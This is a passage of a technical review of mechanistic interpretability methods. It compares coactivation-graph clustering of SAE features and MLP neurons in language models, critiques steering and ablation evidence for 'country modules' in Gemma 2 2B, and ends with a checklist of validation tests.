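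To build the graph, they count how many prompts each pair of neurons shares and convert the count to a z-score, which measures how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance given the two neurons' frequencies. An edge requires at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8.

With so many prompts, even very weak links can pass this threshold. Suppose two neurons are each selected on 1% of ten million prompts. By chance they would share 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 31, so 1,250 shared prompts are enough for a z-score of 8. Such a link is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but its φ is only about 0.0025. Taking connected components of a graph full of such links would probably merge most of the graph into one component.

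### How the Leiden algorithm divides the graph

Shilov and colleagues instead use the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck introduced in 2019. It looks for the division of the graph into communities $c$ with the highest score:

$$\sum_c \left( w_c - \gamma \, \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2} \right)$$

In this formula, $w_c$ is the total weight of the edges inside a community, $n_c$ is its number of neurons, and $n_c(n_c-1)/2$ is its number of possible pairs. The resolution γ is a charge for each pair, so a community is worthwhile only if its average weight per pair exceeds γ. The algorithm works as follows:

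1. Put every neuron in a community of its own.
2. Move neurons one at a time to whichever neighbouring community raises the score most, until no move raises it.
3. Rebuild each community from single neurons, which splits it if its parts are poorly connected.
4. Treat each resulting piece as one node of a smaller graph and return to step 2, until the score stops rising.

For example, two communities of three neurons each have nine possible pairs between them. If the edges between them have a total weight of 900, the average is 100 per pair, so merging the communities raises the score when γ is 64 and lowers it when γ is 128.

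This rule would also help break up chains in a coactivation graph. In the constructed chain of five features from layers 10 to 14, four edges with a total weight of 3.68 connect features that drift from "China" to the final "is". Five features form ten possible pairs, so with γ = 0.5 the whole chain scores 3.68 − 10 × 0.5 = −1.32. Splitting it into two pairs and a single feature scores 0.84, so Leiden would split the chain, while connected components would keep it as one cluster.

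No single value of γ suits every mechanism. The best one, 256, produced communities that explained part of the model's prediction on 5.7% of held-out prompts. Shilov and colleagues raised this to 10.3% by pooling the communities from six values between 32 and 1,024. Adding eight more values raised it by less than 0.1 percentage points. They limited communities to 128 neurons and excluded 17 neurons that were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, much as Deng and colleagues discard dense features.

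### Testing necessity and sufficiency

To count as an explanation for a prompt, a community has to pass three tests within the same set of layers. Each test compares the next-token probabilities before and after an ablation at the final token:

| Test | What the researchers ablate in these layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---:|
| Community necessity | The community's neurons | At least 0.7 |
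| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-influential ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-influential ones | At most 0.2 |

Without the layer test, a community could seem sufficient just because the MLPs in those layers hardly matter for the prompt. Even with the test, "sufficient" only means that the community can replace the remaining MLP neurons in the chosen layers, since attention and all the other layers stay intact.

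The clearest example is a community that makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested six of its neurons, in six layers, on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an". Ablating these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they kept only the six neurons and four that are always influential, out of 86,016 in those layers, the median was 0.053. The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" was "essential", at 75%, but ablating the six neurons changed it to "crucial".

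They also ablated every combination of the six neurons while leaving the rest of those layers switched off. Removing any one neuron, even the most influential, had little effect because the others made up for it. Removing all six raised the average divergence from 0.06 to 4.56. Ablating units one at a time, as Deng and colleagues do to rank components, would have made all six look unimportant. Redundancy varies between communities, however. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

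Deng and colleagues' ablations test only whether a module is necessary. To test whether the modules are sufficient, one could keep the China and capital-city modules and the dense features, ablate all other sparse features in the same layers, and check whether the model still answers "Beijing".

### What the communities cover

The communities explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. This falls to 8.7% if a single community must explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for twelve. Because the tests allow any subset of a community's layers, some communities could pass by chance. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved the communities' sizes and layers. In a comparison using one million prompts, the shuffled communities reached 2.9% and the real ones 9.9%. So the grouping matters,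 but about nine in ten prompts remain unexplained.

In the same comparison, when Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by activation strength instead of estimated influence, coverage dropped to between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. Deng and colleagues also select by activation strength, taking the top five units per layer. Their method may have the same weakness, although SAE features are much sparser than neurons and Deng and colleagues look at every token. An easy test would be to rank the features by estimated influence on "Beijing" and see whether the modules improve.

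Shilov and colleagues had a language model label 5,281 of the communities. Common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42%, while retrieval and computation, a class that includes facts, copying and arithmetic, made up less than 4%. The labels may be inaccurate, but they suggest that clustering over a general corpus mostly finds patterns that are frequent in text. Analysing only the final token probably also lowers the share of retrieval and computation, because a mechanism that detects "China" earlier in the prompt and uses it later would be hard to find.

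### Choosing between a few prompts and a corpus

| Method | Unit | Data | Edge rule | Clustering rule | Causal test of groups | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | SAE features, all layers | One short prompt per graph | Correlation above 0.9 across tokens, adjacent layers | Connected components | Ablation and steering | Joins features that share a token |
| Li and colleagues | SAE features, one layer | 50,000 documents | φ over 256-token blocks | Spectral clustering | None | Follows document type |
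| Clarke and colleagues | SAE features, one layer | About 2 million tokens in one GPT-2 analysis | Jaccard similarity on the same token | Connected groups of up to 200 | None | Misses members that rarely co-occur |
| O'Neill and colleagues | SAE features of embeddings | 153,000 or 272,000 abstracts | Normalised co-occurrence above 0.1 | Maximum spanning tree | Edited search queries | Forces features into a hierarchy |
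| *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* | SAE features, one block | 106,360 scenes | φ of at least 0.35 | Connected components | None for whole clusters | Merges groups at low cutoffs |
| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neurons, 30 layers | 10 million prompts, and 10 million for testing | z-score of at least 8 | Leiden at six resolutions | Necessity and sufficiency | Misses mechanisms that span tokens |

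A few prompts work well when the researcher already has a specific question, especially if the answer is easy to check. A researcher looking for the features behind "capital of China" needs to prompt the model for that capital, and can then check whether steering changes the output to "Abuja". Few passages in a general corpus would involve that fact, so most of the computation would go to processing unrelated text.

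A large corpus is better than hand-written prompts for finding out what groups of features a model has. No one would have written prompts to look for a feature that marks day names without a space. However, someone has to work out afterwards what each group does.

The two approaches could work well together for a China module. A researcher could select candidate features from the three China prompts, then recalculate their correlations over a few thousand varied passages, some about China and some not. Counting features as coactive only when they fire on the same token would limit correlations caused by a shared topic, and the varied wording would separate most features that only shared a position in the prompt. The original prompts could still be used for ablation and steering.

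## What can make a module look more real than it is

Checking a module's features on a few thousand varied passages would expose many that don't belong, but it can't correct faults in the SAEs that produced the features. Steering is also limited, because it shows what a group of features can make the model do, which may differ from what the model does on its own.

### Training the SAE again

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible.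 Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard.

When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained with different seeds and with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the feature it was matched with in the other SAE was just 0.10. Any single SAE therefore lacks some interpretable features that another training run would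 have produced.

We don't know the equivalent figure for Gemma Scope. The overlap was higher for an older type of SAE and lower for larger dictionaries, and the comparison of types didn't include JumpReLU. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed helped another group match features between adjacent layers.

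The shared seed matters for coactivation graphs because their edges all join adjacent layers. Feature 7112 at one layer presumably started training with the same direction as feature 7112 at the next, so features with the same number may be related. If this common start makes neighbouring SAEs divide up an idea in similar ways, their features will correlate more strongly than those of SAEs trained from different seeds. The China component, which runs through nearly all the layers of Gemma 2 2B, might break into several pieces if each layer's SAE had a different seed.

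*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) best addresses the worry about seeds. It estimates, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words. Deng and colleagues chose components with a strong effect on the answer, so those components probably depend mainly on stable features.

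Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can reflect a stable subspace, which different SAEs divide in different ways. For example, suppose that the information about China at one layer occupies three dimensions, and that one SAE has a feature along each axis. A second SAE could instead have features in these directions:

$$\left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right)$$

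No feature in the second SAE has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the first, so by the 0.7 standard the two SAEs share no features. Yet both sets of features span the same three dimensions, and removing everything in those dimensions would have the same effect with either SAE. A module could therefore be more reproducible than its individual features.

That only helps if the coactivation method finds all three features in both SAEs. It may not, because features in different directions also activate differently across the prompt. A replication should compare how the two modules affect the model's answers, because comparing their feature lists could make them look more different than they are.

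### Merged and absorbed features

The size of the dictionary also affects what a module can contain. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented much the same thing. One GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure", while the closest features in an SAE half that size had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. A China module can likewise lack something that the model represents about China because the dictionary has no feature for it.

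Another problem is that a larger dictionary can merge ideas that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Three features for colours and three for shapes can represent all nine combinations, but a blue square needs two active features. An SAE with nine features, one for each combination, represents it with only one. Training rewards using few active features, so it favours the merged version.

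An SAE could have a feature for "China's capital". It would be active only on the capital prompt for China, so the intersection rule would drop it from both the China module and the capital-city module. The feature could still help the model answer "Beijing", unless an ablation in earlier layers kept it from becoming active.

Leask and colleagues tested whether single features can be split into smaller parts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from about four parts on average and captured 55% of the directions' variance. The feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital "E".

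A China feature may also partly represent Asia. If so, ablating it would weaken the model's information about the continent as well as the country. That could help explain why the model's top five capitals were all European after Deng and colleagues ablated the China component. The Nigeria results fit this explanation. Without the Nigeria component, the top tokens were "New" (presumably for New Delhi), "Islamabad", "Kathmandu", "Delhi" and "Tehran", none of them an African capital. Ablating a country's component may therefore remove information about its region too. Comparing the decoder directions of the China features with those of features for Japan and South Korea would be an easy check.

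Absorption can hide this kind of mixing. Chanin and colleagues describe how an SAE may have one feature for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training penalizes two active features more than one. Training can therefore add the "begins with s" direction to the "short" feature and leave the general feature inactive on that word.

A coactivation graph would make an absorbed feature look unusually distinct. In the constructed 32-token prompt, a general country feature was active on all four countries and correlated with the China feature at 0.48. If the China feature had absorbed the general feature, the general feature would be active only on the other three countries, and the correlation would be about −0.06. The graph would separate the two features more clearly, even though the China feature would represent both China and countries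 in general.

Steering from one country to another probably wouldn't reveal whether the China module contains more than China's identity. If it does, ablating it would also remove the information that the question is about a country, but amplifying the Nigeria module would put that information back. A better test is to ablate the China module without amplifying anything, then ask whether China is a country, a river or a person. If the model can no longer answer correctly, the module contains more than China's identity.

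Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and that researchers should choose one to suit the task. This seems reasonable for modules, because the choice of dictionary heavily affects how many features China's module has and whether it starts in the first layer, but has less effect on the finding that ablating the module stops the model from answering "Beijing".

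### What the reconstruction leaves out

When Deng and colleagues manipulate features, they discard the reconstruction error at every layer, and with it any information that the dictionary can't express.

For a single layer, the loss seems small. Leask and colleagues report that a 16,384-feature Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B "recovered" 98.3% of the model's loss. Loss measures prediction error, and the percentage compares two kinds of damage:

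$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero, and $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with them replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 per token and zeroing raises it to 12.5. Recovering 98.3% of the difference gives a loss of 2.67. The increase of 0.17 multiplies the probability of the correct next token by about 0.84 on average.

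If reconstructions at 26 layers each added 0.17, the total increase would be 4.4, which would ruin the model. The actual increase could be much smaller, because information lost at one layer can't be lost again at the next. It could also be larger, because each SAE would receive inputs unlike its training data.

Accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed high when Deng and colleagues ablated country modules, which suggests that the reconstructions do only modest damage. But accuracy measures only whether the model still gives the right answer. If the reconstructions alone lowered the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to 60%, accuracy would stay the same, but the KL divergence would already be about 0.39 (counting all other tokens as one). A component with a score near 0.39 might therefore have no effect of its own.

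The discarded error may also contain information about China, so discarding it could make a module look more complete than it is.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid this by adding the error back, as Chanin and colleagues did. If $z$ is the list of feature activations and $z'$ the edited list, the new residual stream is

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + \big(x - \hat{x}(z)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the reconstruction error. Suppose the model represents China with a strength of 10 in some direction, and the module's features reproduce 8 of it. If we ablate the features and drop the error, nothing is left. If we keep the error, 2 remains, and later layers may still use it. The probability of "Beijing" might then fall to 40% instead of 5%, so the features would explain less of the answer than the drop to 5% suggested.

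When a module spans many layers, a researcher who keeps the reconstruction error should recalculate it at each layer during the ablated run. Reusing errors recorded from the unmodified model would put back information about China that an earlier ablation had removed.

### Features that respond to words

A feature for China should respond to the word "China". Responding to particular words becomes a problem when researchers give a feature a more abstract meaning than the words that activate it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that seemed to represent reasoning. They compared step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and selected up to 100 features whose peak activations differed most between the two. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning.

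In the fourteen main combinations of model, layer and dataset, this significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the selected features. For layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, it significantly increased the activation of 56% and 43% of the features on the two datasets, but only 1% to 2% showed a large increase. So word cues seem to matter less in this model than in the others that Ma and colleagues tested.

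Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then put the remaining features through a harder test. It proposed what each feature responded to and looked for counterexamples. To do this, it wrote text that contained no reasoning but would activate the feature, and it paraphrased the reasoning passages that activated the feature most strongly so that the activation almost disappeared. None of the 248 features tested this way in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of 40 features from Gemma 2 2B. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

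Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour such cues. They treat an activation vector as a fixed cue plus a varied part:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The cue, such as the word "wait", always lies in direction $v_1$. The rest, $bg$, is the reasoning, which spreads over many directions because people can word it in many ways. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if it was smaller than that.

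Suppose the cue has length 1, and the varied part has a typical length of 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, so its coordinates are typically around 0.1. With $\lambda/2 = 0.25$, the cue shrinks to 0.75, but nearly all the varied part's coordinates become zero. The theorem in the paper implies that at most 1.4% of the varied part's squared length remains on average. Gemma Scope's SAEs similarly set small values to zero, but they don't shrink the values that pass their thresholds.

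Relation modules seem more likely than country modules to reflect repeated wording instead of meaning. Every prompt about capitals contains the words "capital city", so the module could consist of features for that phrase rather than for the relation between a country and its capital. Deng and colleagues test steering on questions with a different format, but changing the format doesn't necessarily remove the key word. The translation questions, for example, still name the language and quote the word to translate.

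One could easily test whether the capital-city module responds to more than the phrase. If it does, its features should be active for "the seat of China's government" and inactive for "the firm raised capital in the city". To test the China module, one could replace "China" in the question with "the country with the Great Wall". Any first-layer features for the token "China" should then be inactive. But if the module's features in later layers were inactive too, and ablating the module no longer changed the answer, the module would represent the name more than the country.

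These results don't directly refute the coactivation method. Ma and colleagues judge features one at a time and say that reasoning could still be spread over many features. They also select features for differences in activation, whereas Deng and colleagues select components for their effect on the answer. It would help to run the same search for counterexamples on an ordinary China feature. If Gemini could find counterexamples to that interpretation as well, the score of zero out of 248 would be less striking.

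### Forcing an answer and explaining one

If the Nigeria module passes all these tests, and amplifying it still makes the model answer "Abuja" to a question about China, then its features can produce that answer. But the model may not use them in the same way when someone asks about Nigeria.

The simplest alternative explanation is that amplifying the Nigeria module just raises the logit of "Abuja". We can rule that out for countries, because amplifying the same module also leads to the right answers about currency and language. When Deng and colleagues steered a question about China's language towards Nigeria, "English" came first at 71%, and the top five also included three other languages of Nigeria: "Yoruba", "Ha" (the start of "Hausa") and "Igbo". Amplifying the module evidently brings in a range of knowledge about the country.

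It is harder to rule out that the model gets the right answer by adding separate effects of the country and the question, without looking anything up. For example, amplifying Nigeria might add 5 to the logits of "Abuja", "Naira" and "Yoruba", whatever the question, and a question about capitals might add 5 to "Abuja", "Beijing" and "Paris". With China ablated, "Abuja" would then have the highest total, 10. On a currency question, "Naira" would have the highest total for the same reason.

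That might even be part of how the model normally answers. To measure how much of the steering works this way, one could hold the outputs of all later attention and MLP layers at their values from the unsteered run, so that the amplified features could affect the answer only directly, through the residual stream. If the model still answered "Abuja", the steering would work without the later layers' computation. If it returned to another answer, the later layers must be doing something with the information about Nigeria.

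Amplification can also push the model into a state it never reaches on normal text. To check for this, a researcher could compare the features active in later layers during the steered run with those active on a real question about Nigeria's capital. If they were mostly the same, that would be good evidence that the module acts as a normal input to the rest of the model.

The success rate also doesn't measure how strongly steering favors the correct answer. In one example, Deng and colleagues steered a question about the past tense of "understand" towards capitalization. The correct answer, "Understand", ranked first with only 6.7%, just ahead of "Know" at 6.4%. This is much weaker evidence than "English" at 71%, though both count as successes.

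Testing whether a module is necessary and sufficient, as Shilov and colleagues did for neuron communities, would give evidence closer to the model's normal behaviour, because it doesn't require raising activations artificially.

### SAE steering against simpler methods

Other researchers doubt that SAEs are good at steering. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compares ways of making a model include a chosen concept in its answers. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than SAE steering.

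In this benchmark, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a method that inserts the concept and gets 0 for fluency scores 0 overall.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* treated SAEs unfairly by relying on Neuronpedia's descriptions and using one steering strength for all features. They instead labelled features by how well their activity predicted the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, and they tuned the strength separately for each feature. On Gemma 2 9B, steering then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but it was still worse than prompting. Their results therefore only partly support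 the claim in their title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

Much of the improvement may come from choosing concepts that suit the SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after filtering for features likely to steer well. Someone who wants to steer towards Nigeria can't switch to another concept just because the SAE has a better feature for it. But they also found that Neuronpedia's descriptions were a poor guide to which features would steer well, which supports Deng and colleagues' decision in the coactivation study to look at effects on the output instead.

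In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) studied the case where the concept is fixed in advance, using 15 tasks and ten models, including Gemma 2 2B. For each method, they measured detection (how well a feature's score identifies the concept) separately from intervention (how far manipulating the feature changes the model's answer).

The intervention score averages the rise in the target's probability from strengthening a feature and the fall from weakening it. SAE features had the lowest average of all the methods, at 0.050, or a shift of five percentage points. Choosing SAE features from tokens before the answer, as Deng and colleagues do, raised this to 0.075. The best methods for intervention used gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model would affect its answer. The best method for detection was much simpler.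 It subtracts the average activations for one set of examples from those for a contrasting set.

Part of the difference from the country results comes from a strict limit on how much an intervention could damage the model. Drechsel and Herbold allowed only interventions that kept a language modelling score, 1/(1 + loss), at 99% or more of its original value. If the original loss is 2.5, it can rise only to about 2.54. In the earlier constructed example, replacing a single layer with its SAE reconstruction raised the loss by 0.17, more than four times the allowed increase. Steering methods with a looser limit can produce larger effects.

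None of these three studies tests coactivation modules, and a module may well steer better than a single feature. But the gap between detection and intervention is still relevant, because coactivation groups features by when they are active, which is closer to detection. Features with similar activations may often have different effects, and if so, a clean-looking component can include several features that contribute little to the answer.

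The country experiments need their own simple baseline, which could be built from the existing prompts. We could average the activations over the three Nigeria prompts, subtract the average over the three China prompts, and add the difference to the residual stream when the model answers a question about China. If this produced "Abuja" as reliably as the modules do, SAE features wouldn't be necessary for steering between countries, though they could still help explain what the difference consists of. Prompting is a less relevant baseline, since telling a model to answer about Nigeria reveals very little about where it stores information on that country.

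### A validation checklist

The following checks would address most of these doubts about the China module. Gemma Scope already includes wider SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, so testing another dictionary size should take little compute. Testing the effect of the seed would require training new SAEs.

| Check | What to run | Result that would count against the module |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed selection rule | Develop the rule on five countries, then apply it unchanged to the other five | The selected modules work only for the first five |
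| Held-out prompts and strengths | Tune α on one set of questions and test it on new questions with new wording | Steering success falls sharply on the new questions |
| Random and matched-size groups | Ablate and amplify many other groups with the same number of features and a similar total contribution at each layer | Several of these groups match the module's effect |
| Same-token groups | Use equally many of the strongest sparse features at "China", ignoring correlations | They steer equally well, so the coactivation graph adds nothing |
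| A second SAE | Rebuild the module with a different seed or dictionary size | The new module no longer changes the answers in the same way |
| Error term kept | Repeat the ablation, adding back a freshly calculated reconstruction error at each layer | "Beijing" keeps much of its original probability |
| Paraphrases without the key word | Ask about "the country with the Great Wall", after checking that the unmodified model answers correctly | Ablating the module leaves the answer unchanged |
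| Unrelated tasks | Ablate the module and ask about Japan's capital, translations and verbs | Accuracy falls clearly below that of a run with intact SAE reconstructions |
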